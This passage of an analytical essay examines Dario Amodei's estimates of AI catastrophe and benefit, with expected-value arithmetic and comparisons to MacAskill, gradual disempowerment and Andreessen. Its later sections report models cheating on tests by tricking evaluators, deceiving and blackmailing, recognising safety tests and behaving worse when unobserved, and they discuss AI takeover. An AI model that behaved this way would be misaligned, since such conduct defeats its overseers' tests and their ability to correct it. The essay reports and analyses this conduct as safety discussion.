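Amodei doesn't state the third step, but it uses the same marginal reasoning as his example of the air force that has run out of planes. A drug company will pay to develop a cancer drug because it can sell the drug, but nobody can sell a lower chance of human extinction, since everyone would benefit whether or not they paid. Economists would expect markets to supply plenty of cancer drugs and too little reduction in extinction risk.

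The words "not all" in the first step limit the argument. People who can't pay for a drug don't create much of a market for it, and Amodei gives GDP per person in sub-Saharan Africa as about $2,000, against $75,000 in the United States. He points out that cell phones spread across the region without help from charities, but he thinks getting new medicines there will take a huge effort in philanthropy and political advocacy. Extra effort makes a lot of difference to those benefits, so the argument is no reason to put work on risks ahead of work on delivering them.

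He states the second step without defending it. How much people can change the risks depends on which of Anthropic's three scenarios from 2023 is true. Research makes the most difference in the intermediate scenario, because it would be largely unnecessary in the optimistic one and couldn't make the systems safe in the pessimistic one. The leverage argument is therefore strongest for someone who thinks safety is difficult but possible, which is roughly the view suggested by Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe.

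If market forces will deliver the cures anyway, as the argument holds, Anthropic can take little credit for them, because some other company would have built the AI a bit later. Anthropic therefore can't cite the cures as its main reason for building Claude. Its reason has to be that the world is safer with Anthropic among the leading developers. The company argued this in "Core Views", and its critics dispute it.

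This argument also makes it odd to write a long essay about benefits that are coming anyway. Amodei answers that fear is not enough to motivate people, and that they need a shared goal to rise above their squabbles. He hopes that describing the good future will help people cooperate on the risks.

### What a percentage point of risk is worth

Suppose a catastrophe leaves a future worth nothing and success is worth G. If p is the chance of catastrophe, the expected value of the future is (1 − p)G. The earlier formula for deciding whether to build AI had a separate term for the loss because it compared building AI with not building it. In the leverage argument, Amodei assumes that somebody will build it, so the choice is between different ways of improving the result.

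At p = 25 percent, the top of his 2023 range, the expected value is 0.75G. Removing all the risk would raise it by a third, to G. Cutting the risk by one percentage point, to 24 percent, would raise it to 0.76G. Making success 1.3 percent better without changing the risk would have the same effect, since 0.75 × 1.013G is also about 0.76G.

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected value | Gain from removing all the risk | Improvement in success that equals one point less risk |
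|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.90G | 11 percent | 1.1 percent |
| 25 percent | 0.75G | 33 percent | 1.3 percent |
| 50 percent | 0.50G | 100 percent | 2 percent |

Under the formula, whether to work on reducing risk or on improving a successful future depends on which does more good for the same money. Suppose a government has a billion dollars to spend, and safety research would cut p from 25 to 24 percent. It should fund the research if spending the money on distributing medicines would make a successful future half a percent better, but it should fund the medicines if they would make that future 5 percent better.

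Amodei's leverage argument amounts to a claim about these prices. Companies already spend so much on increasing G that another billion adds little, while far fewer people work on reducing p. The argument is plausible, but he doesn't estimate either price.

The formula explains how Amodei's fear and hope support each other as reasons to act. The expected loss from catastrophe is p × G, so doubling either the probability of catastrophe or the value of success doubles the expected loss. But the value of a good future is no evidence that disaster is likely. If the catastrophe is extinction, G also includes everything people would have enjoyed without AI, so reducing the risk would be worthwhile even if AI never cured anyone.

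Setting the value of catastrophe at zero is a simplification. If humanity recovered and kept a fifth of the value of success, removing one percentage point of risk would be worth 0.008G instead of 0.01G. A permanent worldwide tyranny might have a value below zero, and then removing each point would be worth more than 0.01G.

### What "only" can mean

If every way of falling short of a good future counts as a risk, then risks are by definition the only obstacle to one. Amodei sometimes uses the word this broadly. His January 2026 essay lists five kinds of risk, which together would cover almost every failure: AI systems that pursue their own goals, misuse for destruction, misuse for seizing power, economic disruption, and indirect effects. He describes the last as a catchall for "unknown unknowns", and it includes the possibility that people will fail to find a purpose in life.

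The leverage argument also fails on this reading, because it depends on a contrast between the benefits, which markets will bring, and the risks, which people have to work on. If a poor village's failure to get a malaria vaccine is a risk, then delivering the vaccine reduces risk, and the advice to concentrate on risks doesn't rule out any work.

Suppose instead that "risk" means only misalignment and misuse. Amodei's claim then implies that the good future will follow if developers can control their AI systems and keep them away from terrorists and dictators. But his essay contradicts this. He calls growth of 20 percent a year in poor countries "a dream scenario, not what happens by default". If AI made rich countries richer and did little for poor ones, he would consider it a terrible moral failure, even though it would involve neither misalignment nor misuse.

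Amodei also worries that some people will refuse the new technologies, as some refuse vaccines, and that those who most need help with their decisions might be the first to opt out. He thinks people will probably have to fight for a good replacement for the present economic system.

Democracy is a less clear-cut case. Amodei sees no strong reason to think AI will favor it. The narrow reading covers part of this problem, since a dictator who uses AI to spy on his citizens is misusing it. But it doesn't cover the further struggle between democracy and autocracy that Amodei expects inside each country, even if a coalition of democracies gains the upper hand internationally. At the end of the essay he asks everyone, including AI companies, both to prevent the risks and to realize the benefits fully, and the second request would be unnecessary if risks were the only obstacle.

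A better version of the claim separates obstacles that delay a good future from obstacles that permanently prevent it. Amodei believes bureaucracy makes clinical trials needlessly slow, but a slow trial only postpones a cure. A poor country that doesn't grow in the 2030s can still grow in the 2050s. Extinction is permanent, and a dictatorship with AI police might be too. So he could say that misalignment and misuse are the only obstacles that could permanently prevent a good future. This is narrower than what he wrote and easier to believe, especially about medicine. It is still open to dispute, because people can settle permanently for a mediocre future, or lose control of a good one, without misalignment or misuse.

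### MacAskill on surviving and flourishing

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), an essay for the research organization Forethought, that avoiding catastrophe is not enough for a very good future. He models the future's expected value as the product of two factors, "Surviving" and "Flourishing." Surviving is the probability that humanity avoids a near-term catastrophe such as extinction or permanent disempowerment. Flourishing is how good the future is if humanity avoids such a catastrophe, as a share of the best future people could feasibly achieve.

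This is (1 − p)G again, with a fixed scale for G. The scale lets MacAskill ask how far a surviving future would fall short of the best possible one. For illustration, he puts Surviving at 80 percent and Flourishing at 10 percent, so the future is worth 8 percent of the maximum. Removing every risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10 percent, a gain of two points. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would raise it to 80 percent, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing the risk.

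Using Amodei's 25 percent hardly changes the conclusion. With Surviving at 75 percent and Flourishing at 10, raising Flourishing to 100 percent would be worth 27 times as much as raising Surviving to 100 percent. In general, the factor further from 100 percent is the bigger problem. For a 25 percent chance of catastrophe to be the bigger problem, the future we get by avoiding catastrophe would have to be worth more than three-quarters as much as the best feasible one.

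Amodei may well think risk is the main obstacle to a very good future. He finds something "overdetermined" about his vision, as though many different attempts to imagine a good world would lead to roughly the same place. He believes that fairness, cooperation and autonomy tend to win out over time and that humanity was already heading toward them. William MacAskill, by contrast, thinks a near-best future is a narrow target and that people probably won't converge on it. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, a reader's account of the series, gives an example in which the value of the future is the product of ten factors. If each is 90 percent right, the total is only 35 percent.

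MacAskill also describes a "common-sense utopia", a society like today's without its most glaring flaws and with plenty of the things people now want. He suspects that the step from the present to this utopia may be tiny compared with the step from there to the best feasible future. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes something close to the common-sense utopia. People in such a society are healthy, rich and free, but they might still treat conscious AI systems cruelly or waste the resources of space. Over millions of years, those mistakes could matter more than ending cancer.

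Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement with the formal model, contains another argument against giving priority to survival. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with Flourishing at 19 percent and a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with Flourishing at 1 percent and a 38 percent risk. Overall, Flourishing averages 10 percent and the risk is 20 percent. Now suppose somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Catastrophes are 19 times as likely in the badly run world, so there is a 95 percent chance that the world they saved is badly run. Expected Flourishing in the future they saved is therefore 1.9 percent, about a fifth of the overall average.

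Amodei hopes for a world that distributes medicine fairly and protects democracy, but a world that comes close to losing control of its AI will probably do neither. Forethought concedes that the correlation could run the other way, because faster AI progress might make both a takeover more likely and the best futures better. Either way, the average good future may be a poor guide to the futures that safety work saves.

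MacAskill's numbers depend heavily on what one values. His 10 percent for Flourishing is a defensible guess if the distant future matters most. But for someone who cares most about people alive today, a future without cancer or Alzheimer's disease would already be much of what anyone could want, and survival becomes the bigger problem. MacAskill acknowledges that special obligations to people living now generally favor work on survival. His estimate of the gap also varies widely with the percentages used. Forethought calculates that the Flourishing problem is only 1.9 times as large as the Surviving problem when Surviving is 65 percent and Flourishing is 50 percent, but 9,801 times as large at other values in its range.

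A larger problem is not necessarily a better one to work on, because progress on it may be harder. MacAskill regards this as the strongest objection to his view, and he claims only that flourishing deserves a similar priority to survival, not a higher one. A company can do alignment research on its own, but rules about AI rights or the settlement of space generally need governments to agree. Work on flourishing may also take too long. Forethought thinks work in its most neglected areas looks comparatively better if artificial general intelligence is at least three years away. In October 2024, Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, so he had more reason than most people to put survival first.

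However, Forethought points out that most people don't want to die, and this self-interest weakens the leverage argument. The US government values a life at around $10 million. At that rate, Americans would pay over $1 trillion for a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. Forethought doesn't expect anyone to spend that much, but it does expect people to demand more safety as they see more evidence of danger. If self-interest will bring many of the benefits whatever Amodei does, it may also bring some of the safety. He would need to show that the demand for safety will come too late or won't reach the companies that matter.

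MacAskill and Amodei differ less in their practical advice than in their numbers. MacAskill treats preventing extreme concentrations of human power as part of flourishing, whereas Amodei treats a seizure of power with AI as a risk. If "risk" is read broadly, Amodei's list already includes much of what MacAskill wants.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe that involves neither an AI rebellion nor malicious misuse of AI. They observe that economies, governments and cultures currently serve people's interests fairly well, partly because of voting and consumer choice. A more important reason, they argue, is that none of these systems can function without people. Companies need employees and customers, and governments need taxpayers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and workers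 have received about 60 percent of GDP for over a century.

If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly all work, this dependence disappears. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose out to companies that let AI decide. Workers lose their wages and therefore much of their influence as consumers. A government that gets its revenue from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in states that rely on revenue from natural resources. The changes reinforce one another, because companies that grow rich from AI can spend money on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

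People might not notice their disempowerment for a long time. In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth and may get richer, while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. In the severe version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction.

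If this scenario is right, the first step of the leverage argument looks much weaker. Amodei treats market forces as the source of the benefits and the risks as a separate matter. In this scenario, the competition that makes medicine cheap also removes people from the decisions that affect them, so p rises together with G. A company could align every model it sells and still contribute to the catastrophe.

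Some of Amodei's own suggestions illustrate the problem. For how people might live once AI can do everything, he mentions an economy in which AI systems give humans resources according to what the systems rate as worth rewarding, based ultimately on human values. He admits that this and his other ideas have many possible problems. Kulveit and colleagues would see it as relative disempowerment even if it worked as planned. They similarly worry that state payments such as a universal basic income would make citizens depend on the government for income just when it no longer depended on them for revenue.

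Amodei's best reply is that well-aligned AI would also make people better at defending themselves. If everyone had an adviser as capable as a Nobel laureate, voters could understand complicated laws and organize against bad ones much more easily than now. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates to represent people's interests, along with taxes on AI revenue and compulsory human oversight of critical decisions. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because every company or country that accepts them gives up some profit or power to those that don't. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

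*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is questionable, because people who had lost their incomes would stop buying things and might vote to restrict AI while their votes still counted. But Amodei can't make much use of this objection, because his forecast of a compressed century also needs AI progress to continue.

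By January 2026 Amodei had accepted the central mechanism of gradual disempowerment. He wrote that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population as a whole, that the social contract may fail if this need goes away, and that he worried the process was already beginning. He therefore counts at least one form of gradual disempowerment as a risk, which commits him to something closer to the broad reading. The effect on his catastrophe figure is unknown. If the figure excludes this risk, and the risk has a 10 percent chance of occurring in worlds that avoid every other catastrophe, his 75 percent chance of success falls to 67.5 percent.

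### Andreessen and the cost of caution

Marc Andreessen, a technologist and investor, thinks caution is the obstacle. He published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on October 16, 2023, ten days after Amodei's interview with Bartlett came out. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) describes most of it as a statement of his faith in technology and aversion to regulation. Andreessen believes that AI can save lives "if we let it", and that medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together. Fortune (2023) quoted his warning that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and his view that preventing a life-saving AI from existing is a form of murder.

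Amodei partly agrees. He thinks regulation or misplaced fear has greatly reduced the impact of nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators, and that some of the bureaucracy around clinical trials needlessly delays progress. Andreessen goes much further and applies the same complaint to any slowing of AI.

A columnist for Fortune (2023) replied the next day by asking whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen had to say about the people AI might kill. The first question is not a strong objection, because Amodei's health forecasts begin only when a general-purpose system exists. A pause in developing such systems would delay the cures even if nobody restricted medical research, and Andreessen is right that delay can lead to deaths.

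The second question matters more, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year, so delaying AI by one year would lose at most about 60 million lives, even if AI could prevent every death. With a population of eight billion, each percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. On these numbers, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by at least three-quarters of a percentage point. If developers do nothing useful about safety during that year, people will die without any reduction in the risk.

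Andreessen and Amodei both expect markets to drive AI forward, but they disagree about how large the danger is and whether caution can reduce it. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 percent, removing all the risk would raise the expected value of the future by only about 1 percent, and working on faster progress would probably do more good. At 10 to 25 percent, even a modest reduction in risk can justify a considerable delay.

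Andreessen's complaint exposes a weakness in the first step of the leverage argument. If regulation can hold AI back, the benefits are less inevitable than Amodei suggests. Amodei notes that people mostly adopt new technology when they can choose it individually, and that the technologies society does hold back, such as nuclear power, tend to be those decided on collectively through politics. Italians voted against nuclear power the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy went on to close all its reactors. An AI accident far smaller than the catastrophes Amodei has in mind could provoke a similar vote, so even someone who cares only about getting the cures quickly has a reason to support safety work.

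## 2025: a 25 percent chance of disaster and a 75 percent chance of success

In 2025, Amodei worried mainly that AI was improving faster than people's ability to understand and control it. He wrote an essay about this in April, and in July he answered the people who call him a doomer. In September he gave a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they would go "really, really well". His 2024 essay is harder to reconcile with the 75 percent than with the 25 percent.

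### Looking inside the models

Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* starts from the fact that nobody knows in detail why an AI model does what it does. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but developers train a model on data and end up with billions of numbers they can't read. They can question the model and watch how it behaves, but this works poorly for detecting deception, since a deceptive model would behave well while people were watching. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside the model.

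Researchers first studied single artificial neurons, the small units that make up a model, and found a few that responded to one thing, such as a car. Most neurons in language models responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas, because a model that mixes concepts can store more of them than it has neurons. Anthropic and other groups then used sparse autoencoders, a technique from signal processing, to find combinations of neurons that each stood for a single concept. Anthropic found over 30 million of these "features" in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more, so Anthropic had probably found 3 percent of the total at best.

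Researchers can also turn a feature up or down. When Anthropic amplified the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. Researchers can also trace how one feature activates another. If someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates the one for Texas, which combines with the one for "capital" to activate Austin. To test whether these methods are useful, one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

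In 2025, Amodei hoped for an "MRI for AI" that could reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models, and he said he would bet strongly on it existing within 5 to 10 years, by 2030 to 2035. But he also thought powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027, three to nine years earlier, and he called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. Anthropic's goal was to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

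One of his proposals was to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. He believed this could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability before going on to powerful AI. A year or two would not close a gap of three years or more, so the plan works only if the research goes faster than he was willing to bet or powerful AI comes later than his earliest dates. In a footnote, he doubted that even companies within democracies would slow down to address a risk, and compared the attempt to stopping a freight train with your toe. He thought truly compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown "just barely possible". He also thought that no such evidence existed yet and that interpretability was the most likely way to get it.

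The essay gives no estimate of the chance of catastrophe, but it does support the claim that people can greatly change the risks, a step in the leverage argument that Amodei had left undefended in 2024. It also implies that the risk depends on whether interpretability matures in time. As an invented example, suppose the risk is 10 percent if it does and 35 percent if it doesn't, and there is a 60 percent chance that it doesn't. The overall risk is then 25 percent.

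Interpretability research could make a successful future better as well as make a catastrophe less likely. AI models can predict DNA and protein sequences from patterns that scientists often can't understand, and Amodei expects interpretability to turn some of these patterns into biological knowledge.

### "Doomer" and his father's death

On July 30, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz released an interview with Amodei on Big Technology Podcast (2025). Amodei said he had gone to Princeton to become a theoretical physicist and was working on cosmology when his father died in 2006, after a long illness. The death helped persuade him to switch to biology. Over the next three or four years, the cure rate for his father's disease rose from 50 percent to roughly 95 percent. After years in biology, he came to feel that its problems were too complex for human researchers, who struggled to combine their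 knowledge, and that only AI could overcome those limits.

He told the story to explain why he gets "very angry when people call me a doomer". Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, connects the anger to a public quarrel with Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Kantrowitz had asked Amodei about a criticism he attributed to Huang, that Amodei thinks only he can build AI safely and so wants to control the industry. Amodei called this an "outrageous lie".

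At the old cure rate, 50 out of every 100 patients died, compared with 5 at the new one. For the other 45, survival depended on whether they fell ill before or after the discovery. This is the same harm of delay that Andreessen complains about, and Amodei fully accepts it. The story is good evidence that he wants the cures soon, but it has no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is. It also shows the value of faster medicine more clearly than the need for AI, because people found this cure without powerful AI.

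Whether the label is unfair depends on what "doomer" means. If a doomer is someone who is sure that nobody can build advanced AI safely, Amodei isn't one. He told Kantrowitz he had looked at the arguments for that view and found them "gobbledygook". He also objected to the word because it suggests that he wants to slow AI down, but his position on that was less clear-cut. He said he warned about risks so that a slowdown would not be necessary, but that he would "definitely" argue for slowing down a lot if models got a few years further ahead and developers still had only the alignment techniques of 2025.

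Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that controlling the technology was impossible. But he had written in April that nobody could see inside a model well enough to catch it having deceitful thoughts, so developers might not have such evidence even if control were impossible. Anthropic made a similar point in 2023, warning that its pessimistic scenario could look like its optimistic one until very late.

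Amodei said that some people hear a 5 or 10 percent chance of disaster and conclude that he is "just rolling the dice". He called it a "multi-step game" in which companies build a somewhat more powerful model, test it more intensively than the last one, and respond to what they find. If ten such steps carried equal risks that came to 25 percent overall, the risk at each step would be only about 2.8 percent, so a developer could consider each release fairly safe while still running a one-in-four risk overall.

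Unlike a roll of the dice, a multi-step game lets the players stop when they see a warning. This helps only if the tests reveal the danger before the fatal step and the companies then stop. Amodei had expressed doubts about both conditions in April.

### The question in Washington

On September 17, Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark appeared at the Axios AI+ DC Summit, where Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei asked Amodei for his "(p)doom number". According to Axios, Amodei said he really hated the term, then put the chance of disaster at 25 percent and the chance of success at 75 percent.

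Axios explained p(doom) as the probability that AI goes wrong, "specifically that it destroys humanity". However, in a post that TechRadar reproduces, Axios said the question asked for the probability that AI "ends in disaster". Amodei answered in his own words, so he gave a 25 percent chance of a very bad outcome, not of extinction.

Amodei named several dangers in the same conversation. He said that allowing chip exports to China might turn out to be the "single most disastrous national security decision" of the presidential term (Axios, 2025). He also said that AI was displacing workers faster and faster. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* cites his May forecast that up to half of white-collar jobs could vanish within one to five years and that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent. On stage he suggested taxing AI companies to support people through the transition.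 Windows Central also reports that newer models had learned to cheat on tests by writing programs that trick the evaluators into giving higher marks. When VandeHei asked whether Anthropic feared creating a monster, Clark said the company worried about it a lot and so invested heavily in interpretability.

Jacob Helberg, a White House adviser at the summit, did not share the concern about jobs. Axios (2025) reports that he expected new jobs to appear as they had after the internet boom and saw no need for the government to step in.

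None of the reported remarks connects these dangers to the 25 percent. Windows Central put job losses and the percentage together in its headline, while TechRadar took "really, really badly" to mean existential risks, serious misuse of AI and other threats to whole societies. A few years of 15 percent unemployment would be miserable, but it is hard to believe that Amodei meant to class it with losing control of AI.

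Amodei's estimates are too rough to show that he had become more worried by 2025. In July 2023, Fortune (2023) quoted him as putting the risk at "maybe 10% or 20%", and by October his range was 10 to 25 percent, so 25 percent was already at the top of it. He also described the bad outcome differently each time. Press reports still varied in September 2026, when one Axios article listed his estimate as 10 to 25 percent and another from the same day quoted the 25 percent.

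### The missing middle

Like his 2023 ranges, the two percentages add up to 100. Read literally, they leave no room for a middling outcome, such as AI curing a few cancers and making rich countries somewhat richer.

Amodei had described a middling outcome seven weeks earlier. He told Big Technology Podcast that there was maybe a "20 or 25% chance" that models would stop improving within two years, perhaps for lack of data or computing power. In that case, he said, all his warnings would seem silly and people would make fun of him. If progress stopped for good, his forecasts of cures would presumably look silly too.

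These statements can't all be true if they cover the same possible futures. A 20 to 25 percent chance of a permanent stall and a 25 percent chance of disaster leave at most 50 to 55 percent for success. He could reply that a stall would only be temporary, or that his September figures assumed that progress would continue. If they did, and if a permanent stall is the only outcome between disaster and success, the overall chances would be 19 to 20 percent for disaster, 56 to 60 percent for success and 20 to 25 percent for a stall.

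There is a serious argument that outcomes between disaster and success really are unlikely. An AI system that could cure most diseases could also do enormous harm, so small differences in how people build and control it might lead to very different futures. In a later interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, *Anthropic's Chief on A.I.: ‘We Don’t Know if the Models Are Conscious’*, Amodei wondered whether the good ending is only a small distance from "some of the subtle bad endings". He compared the difference to eating or not eating a particular fruit in a garden.

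This helps explain why he might expect extreme outcomes, but "really, really badly" doesn't easily describe a subtly bad ending. The argument also fits poorly with the mixed future Amodei described in the 2024 essay, where he expected a "messy admixture" of fast and slow progress and guessed that perhaps half of the health benefits would reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years.

A simpler explanation is that he was speaking loosely. In the July 2023 exchange with Fortune, he also guessed that things would go "really well" apart from the 10 or 20 percent risk. That October, he gave the remaining 75 to 90 percent as the chance that everything would go "fine", a much lower standard. Each time, he seems to have estimated the risk and then described the rest as success in whatever words came to mind. If so, he got the 75 percent by subtracting 25 from 100 rather than by estimating it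 separately.

Leaving out middling futures affects what people should work on. Suppose the true chances are 25 percent for disaster, 25 percent for a middling future and 50 percent for success, and that a middling future is worth 30 percent as much as success and a disaster is worth nothing. The expected value is then 57.5 percent of the value of success, compared with 75 percent on Amodei's figures. Turning all the disasters into successes would add 25 percentage points, while turning all the middling futures into successes would add 17.5. If both were equally easy, improving a middling future would therefore be worth 70 percent as much as preventing disaster, but it would be worth nothing if there were no chance of a middling future.

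The two numbers match the 2024 claim that risks are the only thing standing between humanity and a very good future. If that were literally true, every future without a disaster would be very good, so a 25 percent chance of disaster would leave exactly a 75 percent chance of success.

### The 75 percent and the five areas

The 2024 essay describes success in five areas: physical health, mental health, economic development, peace and government, and work and meaning. The chance of success in all five can't be higher than the chance of success in the least likely one.

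In 2024, Amodei may well have thought government was the part of his vision least likely to come true. He wrote that the triumph of liberal democracy and political stability was "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". He gave no number, but people don't usually say this about something they think has a 75 percent chance of happening. If he meant about 50 percent, his full vision had at most about a 50 percent chance of coming true, even if the cures were certain. So either "really, really well" meant less than the full vision, or he had become more hopeful about democracy by September 2025.

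Amodei doesn't seem to have become more hopeful. His 2024 plan for democracies to win relied on keeping advanced chips away from adversaries. In April 2025, he wrote that without export controls he expected the United States and China to reach powerful AI at the same time. By September he was complaining on stage that the US government was letting companies sell chips to China, and, according to Axios, he said chips might be the only advantage the United States had left. It is much more likely that by "really, really well" he meant something short of the full vision.

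The statements could also be consistent if democracy is unlikely to triumph by default but likely to triumph if people fight for it, as Amodei urges them to do. His 75 percent chance of success could depend on people making that effort. The 25 percent chance of disaster would then depend on it too, and the risk without that effort would be higher.

The doubts about democracy also leave room for the missing middle between disaster and success. If democracy has a 50 percent chance of triumph and disaster has a 25 percent chance, futures with neither have at least a 25 percent chance. For example, the world might cure cancer while several powerful dictatorships survive. Amodei thinks AI-powered authoritarianism is "too terrible to contemplate", so he might count some of these futures as disasters. He can't count all of them, because the chance of disaster would then be at least 50 percent.

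Even someone confident about every area would find 75 percent hard to reach. If each of the five had a 90 percent chance of going well and they were independent, the chance of all five going well would be 0.9^5, or about 59 percent. To reach 75 percent, each area would need a chance of about 94 percent. The areas aren't independent, and Amodei expects better health and education to strengthen democracy. If all five always succeeded or failed together, the combined chance would be 90 percent. If no two ever failed together, it would be 50 percent, because each would fail in a different 10 percent of possible futures.

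These calculations leave out the risk of catastrophe. If the 90 percent chances apply only to futures without a catastrophe, the chance of the full vision is 75 percent of 59 percent, or 44 percent. There would also be a 25 percent chance of catastrophe and a 31 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe but having at least one area go wrong.

Whether the 75 percent fits his other statements depends on what he meant by success:

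| Meaning of "really, really well" | Does 75 percent fit? |
|---|---|
| Humanity avoids disaster | Yes, because this is simply the other side of the 25 percent |
| Medicine can cure or prevent most diseases | Yes, if cures are almost certain once humanity avoids disaster, and a stall in AI progress would only delay them |
| Medicine succeeds and poor countries grow by 20 percent a year | Probably not, because Amodei called this growth a "dream scenario" that won't happen by default |
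| All five areas go well, including democracy | No, unless he had become much more hopeful about democracy |

The 25 percent fits all four meanings. It is compatible with a high chance of medical progress, a smaller chance of prosperity in poor countries and an even smaller chance of the full vision. It also fits his anger at being called a doomer, since he thought a good outcome was three times as likely as a disaster. He contradicts himself only if the 75 percent is the chance that nearly everything in the 2024 essay comes true.

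Amodei's answer can't support much more analysis than this, because he gave it offhand on a stage, in response to a question whose wording he disliked. The matching phrases "really, really badly" and "really, really well" sound improvised. His essays are better evidence of what he thinks, and in the 2024 essay he was openly unsure about poverty and democracy. If VandeHei had asked how likely a mediocre future was, Amodei would probably have given a number above zero and put success below 75 percent.

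## January 2026: the essay on risks read against the essay on benefits

Four months after the Axios summit, Amodei published a second long essay about the same technology. Its title, *The Adolescence of Technology*, comes from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask an alien civilization how it survived its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself. Amodei writes that his 2024 essay described a civilization that had already reached adulthood, had dealt with the risks, and was using AI with skill and compassion. The January 2026 essay is about how to reach that point. It makes explicit that the 2024 forecasts, including the cures, assume the world has avoided catastrophe.

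A few days earlier in Davos, Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, had asked Amodei on stage for a preview. He answered that "my take has not changed", according to a World Economic Forum transcript. He said he had no sophisticated reason for writing the positive essay first, and that it had just been easier and more fun to write. In the January essay, he says he wrote it first because people needed something inspiring to fight for. Both reasons may be true, and neither implies that he had become more pessimistic between the two essays.

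The essays seem to contradict each other much less once readers separate how large AI's effects will be from whether they will be good or bad. Amodei expects enormous effects in both essays, and he writes about the good ones in 2024 and the bad ones in 2026. Someone who expects AI to matter about as much as the smartphone will find both essays exaggerated.

### A country of 50 million geniuses

Amodei repeats his 2024 definition of powerful AI in full, including the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2024 he described these geniuses working in laboratories. Now he asks what a national security adviser would think if a real country of 50 million people appeared in about 2027, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think or act ten times as fast as anyone else. He expects that a competent adviser would report perhaps the most serious threat in a century.

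Amodei sees a "decent chance" that powerful AI arrives within one or two years and a "very strong chance" that it arrives within the next few. He bases this partly on what he sees at Anthropic, where some of the best engineers he has met now leave almost all their coding to AI. The company uses that code to build its next model, and he thinks AI may be only one or two years from building its successor without human help. Zvi, who is much more worried than Amodei about what happens after powerful AI arrives, puts the chance of it arriving by the end of 2027 below 10 percent.

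The adviser would worry about five things: AI with hostile goals of its own (autonomy risk, in Amodei's terms), terrorism, seizures of power, economic disruption and the indirect effects of rapid change. Most of these are the other side of a benefit he forecast in 2024:

| Area of the 2024 essay | Benefit | Danger in the January 2026 essay |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and physical health | Cures for most diseases and a doubled lifespan | Biological weapons, and risky changes to human biology |
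| Neuroscience and mental health | Cures for most mental illness | Propaganda that works like brainwashing, addiction to AI, and attempts to raise intelligence that leave people unstable |
| Economic development | Rapid growth in poor countries | Wealth concentrated in Silicon Valley and a few personal fortunes |
| Peace and government | Stronger democracies | Dictatorships that nobody can overthrow |
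| Work and meaning | Plenty for everyone, and time for projects and relationships | Mass displacement of workers, and loss of purpose |

Autonomy risk has no row of its own because an AI that took over the world could ruin all five areas. The essays match least well on economic development. Amodei gave poor countries a section in the 2024 essay, but in the January essay he wrote mostly about workers and fortunes in rich ones. This is a gap because the East Asian growth he cited as a precedent in 2024 relied heavily on cheap factory labor, and poor countries can't easily repeat it if AI-controlled robots are cheaper.

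### How an AI could acquire bad motives

Amodei argues that AI does things people did not train it to do. Developers "grow" a model more than they build it, and he says models have already shown obsessions, deception, blackmail and cheating. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where it could. Claude cheated, decided that it must be a "bad person", and then behaved destructively in other ways. The researchers solved the problem by asking Claude to cheat whenever it could, explaining that this would help them understand the environments. Claude could then cheat and still see itself as good.

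The repair worked, but the fault would have been hard to predict. Amodei worries that training contains a vast number of such traps, and that some will become obvious only when a model is too powerful to correct. A model might pick up the idea of rebellion from science fiction, or conclude that humans deserve extermination because they eat animals. He compares the risk to the chance that a child raised with decent values grows up to be violent anyway.

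Amodei isn't reassured by the argument that companies test their models before releasing them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognize some of its safety tests as tests. When researchers altered another model's internal beliefs so that it thought nobody was testing it, it behaved worse. A balance of power among many AI systems may not help either, because companies use similar training methods and their systems could all fail in the same way.

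Anthropic's main defense is to train Claude on a written constitution that describes the values and character it should have. Amodei thought the company could realistically get Claude to "almost never" violate its spirit by the end of 2026. Together with interpretability, monitoring and legislation, this makes him optimistic about autonomy risk. "Almost never" is a demanding standard for a product, but it is less comforting when there are millions of copies. If each of 50 million copies had a one-in-a-million chance of going badly wrong, about 50 would.

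### Cures and weapons

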